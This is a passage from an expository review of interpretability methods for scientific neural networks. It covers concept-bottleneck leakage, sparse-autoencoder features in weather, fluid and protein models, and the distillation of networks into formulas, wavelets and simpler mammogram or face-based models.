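$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the knee example, $H(y)$ is 1.5 bits. Knowing the true concept reduces it by 1 bit, and knowing the model's value for the concept reduces it by all 1.5, so the leakage is $(1.5 - 1)/1.5$, or one third. A second score measures how much extra information the concept values carry about each other.

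Parisini and colleagues also replaced a model's predicted concept values with the true ones and measured how much less accurate it was than a model whose final stage was trained on true values. They built two models for an artificial image task, both with 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the final answer. When they substituted the true values, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss ranged from 0.49, for skin lesions, to 0.84. The score is a useful warning, but it can't replace a direct test with human-measured values.

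*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of bottleneck on three sets of photographs. Hard bottlenecks round each concept to yes or no before the final prediction, and they leaked almost nothing. Soft bottlenecks pass on graded values or longer lists of numbers. The table shows the percentage of photographs each type classified correctly.

| Photographs | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
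|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| Objects (PartImageNet) | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |
| Objects (Pascal-Part) | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, so many classes share the same description. A model that received the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. Most of the soft bottlenecks' accuracy on this dataset must therefore come from information that the concept labels don't contain, and someone who entered the true concept values could not expect to match that accuracy.

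Alshami and colleagues also tested whether the models recognise the concepts themselves, using artificial bird images in which one attribute, such as wing colour, differs from what is normal for the species. The models identified concepts in ordinary photographs with up to 96% accuracy, but detected the changed attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases. They had probably learned which attributes go with which species rather than how to recognise each attribute in the image.

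### Attempts to reduce leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a value for containing information about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty that, for yes-or-no concepts, pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, leaving less room for distinctions such as that between 0.7 and 0.9.

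Alshami and colleagues included this method among their soft bottlenecks. On PartImageNet it reached 72%, far above the 12% achievable from the true concepts, so much of the leakage must have remained under their settings. On the bird photographs its concept accuracy was only 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the other models.

Other penalties have had partial success. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a penalty on leakage reduced the score from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error in the concepts. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, limit how much information about the image the concept values can carry. They report less leakage. Accuracy on bird photographs rose for every type of bottleneck they tested, in one case from 70.8% to 72.7%, but some types became slightly less accurate on a set of animal photographs.

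A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives one design a score of just 0.0017, even though it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses the concept values. Shuffling the concepts is a further check, because a model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that its new design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an older design that needs no human concept labels leaked strongly.

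*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is harmless, and often necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. That is reasonable if the network will always supply the concept values, but any accuracy that depends on leakage disappears when people supply them instead.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover, so the model may encode signs of spread in its value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that value would unknowingly delete those signs. Doctors can solve this by scanning the patient for metastases and adding the result as another concept. When nobody knows which concept is missing, researchers have to look for features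 without labels.

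## Sparse autoencoders on scientific models

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that can search another network's activations for features without labels. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models that forecast weather, simulate fluids and predict the shapes of proteins. In these fields, they can compare each feature with quantities that instruments already measure.

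### Why one unit responds to several things

A layer can represent more properties of its input than it has units if each property corresponds to a pattern across several units. Suppose a weather model has a layer with two units, and a cyclone produces the activations (1, 0), sea ice (0, 1) and rainforest (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to both cyclones and rainforest, which have little in common. If its activation is 0.6, the place could have a rainforest or a weak cyclone, and only the second unit shows which. The overlap does little harm because the three rarely occur in the same place. This arrangement, called superposition, can arise when a network represents more of these rarely active properties than it has dimensions, according to *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026).

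In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) measured this kind of mixing in AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite data in 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. They compared the numbers with 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland, and found that a typical number tracked 12 of the groups. When they applied a sparse autoencoder, 88% of its features tracked at most one group, and most tracked none. An autoencoder with a random dictionary gave the same pattern, so features that match few concepts are not necessarily meaningful.

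### From activations to features and back

Let $v$ be the list of activations in a layer. A top-k sparse autoencoder computes

$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\alpha + b.$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives every dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting scores, $\alpha$, are the values of the features. Each column of the decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. The reconstruction $\hat{v}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant offset $b$. Training adjusts $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and $b$ to make the reconstruction error $\lVert v - \hat{v}\rVert^2$ small across a large collection of activations.

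In the two-unit example, suppose the dictionary contains the three directions above, with $b = 0$ and $k = 1$, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the activations (1, 2), the scores are 1 for cyclone, 2 for sea ice and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for rainforest. TopK keeps only the rainforest score. The decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves a squared error of 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16. Using sea ice instead would give (0, 2) and a squared error of 1.

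In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand, and training doesn't label them. Researchers also have to choose $k$ and the size of the dictionary. A larger $k$ reduces the error but makes the result harder to interpret, because each input activates more features. Some dictionary entries stop being used during training. To bring them back, researchers often add a second term to the error that fits them to whatever the active entries missed.

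### Sea ice and cyclones in GraphCast

GraphCast is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts global weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. Repeating this step gives longer forecasts. The network has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a record of past states of the atmosphere, estimated by combining observations with a physical model. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 activations at each point in each of 16 layers.

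In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran the model for one prediction step on every six-hourly ERA5 snapshot from 1979 to 2019, which produced 2.39 billion activation vectors per layer. They trained several autoencoders on layer 8 and focused on one with 4,096 dictionary entries, of which 32 could be active at each point.

Many of the features followed daily or yearly cycles. One was active over rainforests during the day, and another followed the belt of heavy rain near the equator. The most surprising were two features that tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year, even though GraphCast receives no data on ice. It may have inferred the ice from its effects on the air above. But MacMillan and Ouellette stress that they found only a correlation, and anything that follows the seasons closely will correlate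 with sea ice. A better test would be whether the features also track differences between years, such as unusually little ice one September.

To see how much of this GraphCast had learned, MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights. The features it found also had daily and yearly cycles, which come from the weather data, so the cycles alone are not evidence of learning. Comparing the most active features by eye, they found that those of the random network mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked more like weather.

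For cyclones they had labels, from a dataset in which volunteers had outlined cyclones on weather maps. For each feature, they trained a probe to tell from that feature alone whether a mesh point lies inside a cyclone. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged points that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of cyclone points that it flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

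On data from 2019 to 2021, the best feature reached 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. That feature was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones occur and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida.

The gap is real, but it understates how much information the single units contain. Only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so a detector that flagged every cyclone point and just 1% of the others would have a precision of about 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02, despite being far better than guessing. The autoencoder's advantage also varied between phenomena. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, the best single unit reached an F1 of 0.30, close to the autoencoder features. No feature detected atmospheric blocking, in which a weather pattern stays in place for days, with an F1 above 0.1. An F1 of 0.48 is modest for a measuring instrument, and a simple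 rule based on air pressure and wind would have been a more useful comparison than a single unit.

Some features had nothing to do with the weather. They were active at particular points of GraphCast's mesh, where some points have long-range connections that others lack. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features "grid-locked" and left open whether they help or harm the forecasts. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) found that one of them helps. When they set it to zero, the error in a standard measure of global pressure patterns rose by 19% after 48 hours. Removing a feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. GraphCast therefore relies on at least one feature that no instrument could measure, because it describes the mesh and not the atmosphere. A simpler model that used only the physical features would have to replace it or do without it.

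### Changing a feature and rerunning the forecast

MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether the cyclone feature affects GraphCast's forecasts. At every step they replaced the activations $v$ in layer 8 by

$$v_{\mathrm{new}} = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,w_f,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the value of the cyclone feature, $w_f$ is its dictionary direction and $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the feature becomes 10% stronger and everything else in the layer stays the same, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

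They started from Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as it began to strengthen rapidly, and ran ten-day forecasts with $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Larger values of $\gamma$ produced a stronger predicted hurricane. At 0.5 the hurricane grew without limit, which is physically impossible, but in all the other runs it kept roughly to its path and weakened over land. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

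They then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws that GraphCast doesn't enforce. Around the eye of a hurricane, for example, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre should balance the forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{u^2}{r} + f u,$$

where $u$ is the wind speed around the eye, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the strength of gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, wind and pressure rose together and stayed in balance. This might mean that the feature captures a cyclone as a whole, with its winds and its low pressure. But the later layers may also turn any disturbed activations back into realistic weather, and MacMillan and Ouellette say that their test can't separate the two explanations.

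Gu and Last studied seven cyclones whose strength GraphCast had underestimated. They looked at two other features, one associated with rising air (convection) and one with rotation near the surface. When they reduced either feature to its normal level for calm weather, the pressure drop at the storm's centre shrank by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for convection and 3.0 hPa for rotation. Reducing unrelated features in the same way changed it by less than 0.1 hPa. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the unrelated features were only about 2% as active inside the storms, so there was little to remove.

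Amplifying the convection feature reduced the forecasts' pressure error by a median of 51%, and amplifying the rotation feature reduced it by a median of 42%. These figures use the best amplification for each storm, which a forecaster couldn't know in advance. When Gu and Last chose the amplification using the other six storms, the convection feature raised the median error from 6.4 hPa in the unaltered forecasts to 7.4 hPa, while the rotation feature reduced it to 2.5 hPa. But adding the average pressure error of the other six storms to the forecast, without using any features, reduced it to 2.3 hPa. This correction had an advantage in the comparison because all seven storms were of the same kind.

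All these errors are measured against ERA5, whose coarse grid smooths out the centres of storms. For these seven storms, ERA5's lowest pressure was more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. Even if a feature brings GraphCast within 2.5 hPa of ERA5, GraphCast's pressure may therefore still be far from the pressure measured in the storm.

Researchers may also be unable to control a quantity by adjusting a single feature. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, studied a network that simulates the regular swirls behind a cylinder in a stream. They tried to shift the timing of the swirls by a third of a cycle. Multiplying individual features by constants more than doubled the squared error. They then used pairs of features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. The timing can be read only from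 both features in such a pair. Rotating these pairs together reduced the error by 26%, although they chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the test.

### Enstrophy in a fluid model

The results for GraphCast don't carry over easily to Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from plasmas to sound waves. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) chose one of the simplest systems, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into swirls. They trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features, 32 of them active at a time, on 2,816 activations from the middle of the network.

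Nobody could inspect that many features by hand, so they ranked them by how well each one followed enstrophy, a standard measure of how much a fluid is swirling:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2\,dx,$$

where $\omega$ is the local rate of spin. For one reference simulation, they added up each feature's activation over the whole fluid at every time step and computed its rank correlation with enstrophy. The best feature reached 0.85.

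To estimate what correlations would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recalculated the correlations. Only 1% of the shuffled results exceeded 0.30, compared with about 10% of the real features, or 6% according to one figure caption. By either figure, well over a thousand features exceed the threshold, and we can't tell from correlation alone which of them affect Walrus's predictions.

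Maps of the features were not much clearer. Early in two simulations with different viscosities, the same features marked the same bands of fluid. A few dozen steps later, the maps no longer resembled each other, and features that had marked one kind of swirl no longer marked others of similar shape. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't say whether Walrus lacks a stable representation of the flow or whether their method missed it, since they used one layer and one autoencoder and judged the maps by eye. They also didn't test whether changing the features would change the predictions.

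The contrast with GraphCast is partly due to the data that features were compared against. Cyclone labels mark where and when a feature should be active, at tens of thousands of points in every snapshot, whereas enstrophy is a single number per time step, so many features can match its curve.

### Does shuffling give a fair comparison?

Enstrophy changes smoothly from one time step to the next. Shuffling its values destroys this smoothness, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. Suppose the enstrophy of a fluid and the charge of a phone battery both fall steadily for an hour. Their rank correlation is 1, although they are unrelated. Shuffling one series almost eliminates the correlation, so a test based on shuffling would report an extremely significant relationship.

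A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. If neighbouring values in both series have a correlation of $\phi$, then $n$ time steps contain about as much information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\phi^2}{1+\phi^2}$$

independent ones. The simulations run for 200 steps. With $\phi = 0.95$, an assumed value, 200 steps are worth about 10, and the correlation that unrelated series exceed 1% of the time rises to about 0.7. Among 22,528 unrelated features, roughly 20 would then reach 0.85 by chance. The best feature in Walrus may well follow enstrophy for a good reason, but the shuffling test can't establish it.

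*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that naive shuffling makes results look more significant than they are. One remedy is to keep each series smooth and destroy only the relationship between the series. *Putting the "dynamic" back into dynamic functional connectivity*, a study of brain activity, does this by splitting each series into waves of different frequencies, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding the waves back together. But this method suits series that fluctuate around a stable level, whereas the fluid starts in layers and ends up mixed.

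Researchers can run a better test if they have many simulations. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* points out that a single pair of smooth series amounts to one trial, like studying diabetes and vision loss in a single patient. With 20 or more comparable trials, researchers can check whether two quantities correlate more strongly within trials than between them. For Walrus, they could run simulations with the same viscosity but different starting conditions, then correlate each feature in one run with the enstrophy in the others. If the correlation is still about 0.85, the feature only tracks the trend that all the runs share.

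Gu and Last used a similar idea for maps. Before labelling a GraphCast feature "rotation", they shifted its map to 127 other longitudes, which preserved its shape and latitude but broke any link with that day's weather. They kept a label only if the map matched the weather better in its real position than in the shifted ones.

### Proteins and a database of known sites

Biologists can also check features against curated databases that record what each part of a protein does. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. They showed a language model examples of where each feature was active, had it describe the feature in a sentence, and then tested the description against the SwissProt database.

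If a feature is described as marking histidines that bind zinc, two claims need checking: that the feature is active on histidine, one of the 20 common amino acids, and that the histidines that activate it bind zinc more often than histidines in general. If 1% of all histidines bind zinc but 10% of those that activate the feature do, the enrichment is tenfold, and the feature's preference for histidine can't by itself explain it.

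Jedryszek and Crook tested 17 features that had passed an earlier screening. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its role held up. A description can therefore sound convincing but be wrong about the amino acid's role, which is what biologists care about. The four zinc-binding features did well, with 6- to 13-fold enrichment.

The most specific feature marked the histidine in histidine–arginine–aspartate (HRD), a short sequence that many kinases, a class of enzymes, need in order to work. The enrichment was 114-fold, and in proteins containing the sequence the feature was active on no other histidine. However, it was active in only 9 of the 23 copies in the data. The feature corresponds to a real biological pattern, but a text search for "HRD" measures it better because it finds all 23 copies.

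Most features match nothing in the databases. *RumiFold* (2026) trains a language model to fold proteins and reports that 13.7% of the features matched known annotations, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The unmatched features may include undiscovered biology, but they may also include patterns that only reflect how the network works, like GraphCast's grid-locked features.

### From a correlation to a measurement

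GraphCast's cyclone feature correlates with a measured quantity but is not one itself. It has no unit or stated precision. It also fails the first test on the checklist for measurable features, because computing its value requires running the first eight layers of GraphCast and then an autoencoder with about 4.2 million weights. The result also depends on which autoencoder is used. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer, and the F1 of the best cyclone feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512.

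It is unclear which moment the cyclone feature describes. Liu and colleagues compared the best cyclone feature in each layer with the storm's current position and its position six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, the feature usually matched the later position better. The feature was also weak and patchy while Hurricane Dorian was forming in 2019, and followed the storm closely only once Dorian was strong.

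One way to test a feature's name directly is to use the feature on new cases. The developers of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, reported a feature for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into bacterial DNA. The benchmark study *LAMBDA* used this feature to search for prophages in a new set of genomes. The feature marked them clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 with labels. That is respectable for a feature found without labels, but a biologist with a new genome can't tell beforehand whether the feature will be noisy on it.

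A feature can still help scientists decide what to measure, if they can replace it with a procedure that doesn't need the network. For example, satellites already measure sea-ice extent, so researchers could add those measurements to a simpler forecasting model and see whether its predictions improve. If they did, the sea-ice features would have identified a useful input that GraphCast's designers had left out. Protein features could save more laboratory work. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that by 2025 a leading database contained only about 350 short functional sequences, because finding them by experiment is slow. A list of candidate sites would help a laboratory decide where to look first.

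Measuring a feature costs money, so a correlation alone is a weak reason to do it. The case is stronger if changing the feature also changes the network's predictions, and if the feature predicts the outcome on new data beyond what known quantities explain. An effect on the predictions isn't enough by itself, as the grid-locked feature shows. Researchers also have to find out what the inputs that activate the feature have in common.

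That last step may be hardest for the most influential features. Migliorini and colleagues tried to reproduce the predictions of Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, about how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. A linear model on 291 of their 16,384 features explained about 53% of the variation in these predictions. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecules, which have few annotations, so nobody could name these features. A chemist could examine the molecules that activate one of them, propose a property the molecules share, such as charge or flexibility, and measure it directly. The chemist would then have to test that property against binding strengths measured in the laboratory, because the 53% refers only to Boltz-2's predictions.

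## Replacing the network with a formula or a human-defined measurement

Scorzato's remedy requires discarding the network after using it to identify possible measurements. Fitting a simpler model to reproduce what a trained network does is called distillation, and a few research teams have gone on to run the simpler model without the network. Physicists replaced the network with a formula, statisticians with a wave-shaped pattern, and economists with ratings that people assign by eye. A team working on breast cancer simplified a network considerably, but the replacement still contains most of the image-processing layers.

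### Finding a formula inside a network

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits data. The program combines and alters candidate formulas at random and keeps those that are accurate and short. When the data has many variables, there are too many candidates to search. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses a network to split a large problem into parts small enough for this search.

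Their main example is a group of particles that attract or repel each other. They train a graph network, which handles the particles in pairs. For each pair, a first small network $\phi^e$ takes the properties of both particles and produces a list of numbers, the message. The messages that reach a particle are added up, and a second small network $\phi^v$ turns the total into a predicted acceleration:

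$$\bar{e}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j), \qquad \hat{a}_i = \phi^v(v_i, \bar{e}_i),$$

where $v_i$ lists the mass, charge, position and velocity of particle $i$. Newton's mechanics has the same structure. The forces from all the other particles add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration.

After training, Cranmer and colleagues record the inputs and outputs of $\phi^e$ and search for a formula that reproduces the mapping, then do the same for $\phi^v$. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search would have to cover $10^{18}$ combinations, while two separate searches cover only two billion candidates. They then join the two formulas and refit the constants to the original data, so the network supplies only the form of the equation. A search on raw data from six particles, without a network to divide up the problem, produced a meaningless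 formula that fitted badly.

The method works only if the messages are short. Suppose the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore the masses. With one neighbour, $\phi^v$ must turn that neighbour's message into its force. With two neighbours, it must turn the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces, so

$$\phi^v(e_1 + e_2) = \phi^v(e_1) + \phi^v(e_2),$$

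which makes $\phi^v$ linear. If a message has exactly as many numbers as a force has components, two in a plane or three in space, we can normally run $\phi^v$ backwards. Each message is then the true force after a fixed linear mixing, such as a rotation. If a message has 100 numbers, many different messages can produce the same force, and the argument breaks down.

Cranmer and colleagues checked this on simulations of springs, electric charges and two kinds of gravity-like attraction, each in two and three dimensions. The search recovered all eight force laws when messages had two or three numbers, but none when they had 100. They also tried two penalties that push the network to use as few of the 100 numbers as possible, which is useful when nobody knows beforehand how many are needed. The search recovered six of the laws with one penalty and four with the other.

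The networks with unrestricted messages predicted accelerations about as accurately as those with short messages. Researchers therefore can't tell from a good test score whether a formula can be extracted from a network. They have to plan for extraction before training, so this approach doesn't help a hospital that has already bought its classifier.

### A formula for dark matter

Physicists already knew the laws in those simulations. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict the overdensity $\delta$ at each halo, which is the amount by which the density there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. Their data came from one simulated universe with 215,854 halos. Only one of the 100 numbers in the trained network's messages varied noticeably, and the search gave

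$$\hat{\delta}_i = C_1 + \frac{S_i}{C_3 M_i + C_2}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_j + C_4}{(C_6\,d_{ij})^{C_7} + C_5},$$

where $M_i$ is the mass of halo $i$, $d_{ij}$ is its distance from halo $j$, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. The formula had an average error of 0.088. A formula that scientists had designed by hand, using the total mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121.

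To test the formula outside its training range, they removed the one-fifth of halos with $\delta$ above 1 and repeated the procedure. The search found a formula of the same form. They compared this formula with the network on both the removed and the remaining halos.

| Average error in $\delta$ | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Halos used for training | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Denser halos, not used for training | 0.142 | 0.089 |

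Replacing the network raised the error by 28% within the training range and lowered it by 37% outside. The 28% may overstate the loss of accuracy, because a network can partly memorise the halos it trains on. The improvement outside the range supports Scorzato's expectation that a short model is easier to trust on new cases, but the denser halos came from the same simulation, with the same simulated physics. A harder test would use halos from a different simulation program, since that kind of change caused the galaxy model Doboszewski and Elder describe to fail.

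The formula is also more like the hand-designed one than it appears. The fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, which is so large that a neighbour 20% inside a certain radius counts for about 99% of its full weight, while one 20% outside counts for about 2%. The sum is therefore close to the total mass within a fixed radius. Cranmer and colleagues also smoothed the density before calculating $\delta$, so the cutoff may partly reflect that smoothing.

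The formula has seven constants and one line of algebra, well within the length that Scorzato allows for a typical scientific model, and it needs no network. But it uses halo masses, which the simulation gives exactly and astronomers have to infer. Cranmer and colleagues point out that velocities are the most direct information available from observations, so they looked for a second formula that uses velocities instead of masses. Its error was 0.120, practically the same as that of the hand-designed formula, so most of the first formula's improvement depended on a quantity that is hard to measure.

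### Wavelets that condense a network

Particles and halos come in natural pairs, but many scientific signals don't divide up so neatly. For these, researchers can use wavelets, short wave-shaped patterns that they stretch and slide along a signal. At each width $j$ and position $n$, a wavelet coefficient measures how well the signal matches the pattern:

$$d_j[n] = \int x(t)\,\psi_{j,n}(t)\,dt.$$

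The simplest wavelet subtracts the second of two neighbouring values from the first and divides the result by $\sqrt{2}$. A steady signal of 5 and 5 gives a coefficient of 0, and a drop from 5 to 1 gives about 2.8. A short program can calculate these coefficients directly from the data, so they pass the checklist's first test.

People usually take the pattern from a textbook. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, instead adjust its shape until it gives a concise description of a trained network $f$. They minimise

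$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i W(x_i) + \gamma \sum_i \lVert a_f(x_i)\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding each signal $x_i$ from its coefficients. The second, $W$, keeps the pattern a valid wavelet and favours patterns that give each signal few large coefficients. In the third, $a_f(x_i)$ lists how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each coefficient. Minimising the total size of these responses pushes most of them towards zero, so a few coefficients account for most of the output. $\gamma$ sets how much the network influences the pattern. After finding the pattern, the method discards the network and fits a simple model to the coefficients.

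Their first test was on how cells take in material from outside. A coat of the protein clathrin forms around the material, and a second protein, auxilin, arrives only if the uptake succeeds. The models predicted the amount of auxilin from the brightness of the clathrin over time, with 2,936 recordings for training and 1,005 for testing. A linear model replaced the network, using 30 features: the six largest coefficients at each of five widths. The table shows the share of the variation in auxilin that each model explained. The second row comes from *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021).

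| Model | Variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Textbook wavelet | 0.197 |
| Wavelet adapted to the data alone | 0.231 |
| Network | 0.237 |
| Wavelet adapted to the data and the network | about 0.26 |

Roughly half of the improvement over the textbook wavelet came from adapting the pattern to the data, and the rest came from the network. With about a thousand test recordings, each $R^2$ is uncertain by around 0.02, so the final model's lead over the network may be partly due to chance, but there is little sign that discarding the network reduced accuracy. All four models left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

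The learned pattern is easy to interpret. It responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which is what biologists expect when a coat forms and then falls apart. Five runs with different random seeds gave similar patterns.

The second test was to estimate $\Omega_m$, the universe's total matter density, from 100,000 maps of how matter is distributed across the sky in ten simulated universes. Ha and colleagues cut the learned wavelets down to four filters of three by three pixels, measured the steepness of every peak in a map, and picked the simulated universe whose typical peaks matched best. This method had a typical error of 0.0103, compared with 0.0116 for an 18-layer network and 0.0126 for the best standard filter.

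That comparison favours the filters. Every test map came from one of the same ten universes, so a correct pick had no error, while the network could output any number. The real universe won't be on the list. If its $\Omega_m$ were 0.23, the two nearest entries would be 0.202 and 0.260, so the best pick would be off by 0.028. A fairer comparison would round the network's answers to the ten listed values, or test both methods on universes that neither had seen.

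### Left-right differences in mammograms

The network Mirai estimates from a mammogram how likely a patient is to develop breast cancer within one to five years. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients. Nobody had been able to explain its predictions. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave Mirai examinations in which one side was a mirror image of the other. It predicted a low risk every time, even when the images contained lesions that called for treatment or further tests, so it evidently relied heavily on differences between the two breasts.

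They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this idea. It keeps Mirai's first stage, an 18-layer image network that turns each mammogram into a grid of learned features, and replaces the rest with a short calculation. The calculation compares the features of the left and right breasts at each location, finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two standard views, and averages the two results.

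On 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so AsymMirai lost about 15% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 24% at five. At three years, the loss was about 15% for white patients and 32% for African American patients, although both figures have wide margins of error. Anyone replacing a network should therefore measure this loss separately for each group of patients the new model will be used on.

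AsymMirai's risk scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so they account for about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Donnelly and colleagues accept that Mirai also uses information other than asymmetry.

A radiologist can see which area produced AsymMirai's score and can sometimes tell that the score is wrong. In one false alarm, an implant was visible in the image of only one breast, and in another, the patient was poorly positioned. Donnelly and colleagues report a three-year AUC of 0.92 for patients in whom the model highlighted nearly the same area at successive screenings. But only five of the 549 patients in this group developed cancer, far too few to establish that the model is this accurate for them.

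AsymMirai still contains a network. It subtracts learned features, so a radiologist can't calculate the score with a ruler, and the weights of all 18 layers remain among the assumptions. Any weaknesses in those layers can also carry over to AsymMirai. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, Mirai scored 0.63 on a measure similar to AUC for images from one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 for images from another's. The margins of error overlap widely, but if the difference is real and comes from the image layers, AsymMirai will probably share it.

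To remove the network entirely, researchers would have to measure asymmetry in the images themselves, for instance by comparing the amount of dense tissue at matching locations. Donnelly and colleagues mention a 2013 model that used hand-designed measures of this kind, but they don't compare AsymMirai with it. Comparing the two models would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the learned features.

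### Letting people name the difference

A network may also respond to something that people can see but haven't thought of measuring. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a procedure for finding such features and tried it on American judges' decisions about which defendants wait for trial in jail. They trained a network to predict these decisions from the defendant's police photograph alone, using 22,696 cases from one county in North Carolina, and tested it on 9,604 others. This network predicts the behaviour of judges, unlike the one that was claimed to recognise criminals.

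The network had an AUC of 0.625. A model that also used the charge and the criminal record reached 0.780. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted risk of detention 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Known influences such as gender, skin colour and apparent trustworthiness, together with people's guesses about the judges' decisions, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

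To find out what else mattered, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except in the predicted risk. They paid participants to guess which face in each pair had the higher risk and told them whether they were right. Accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

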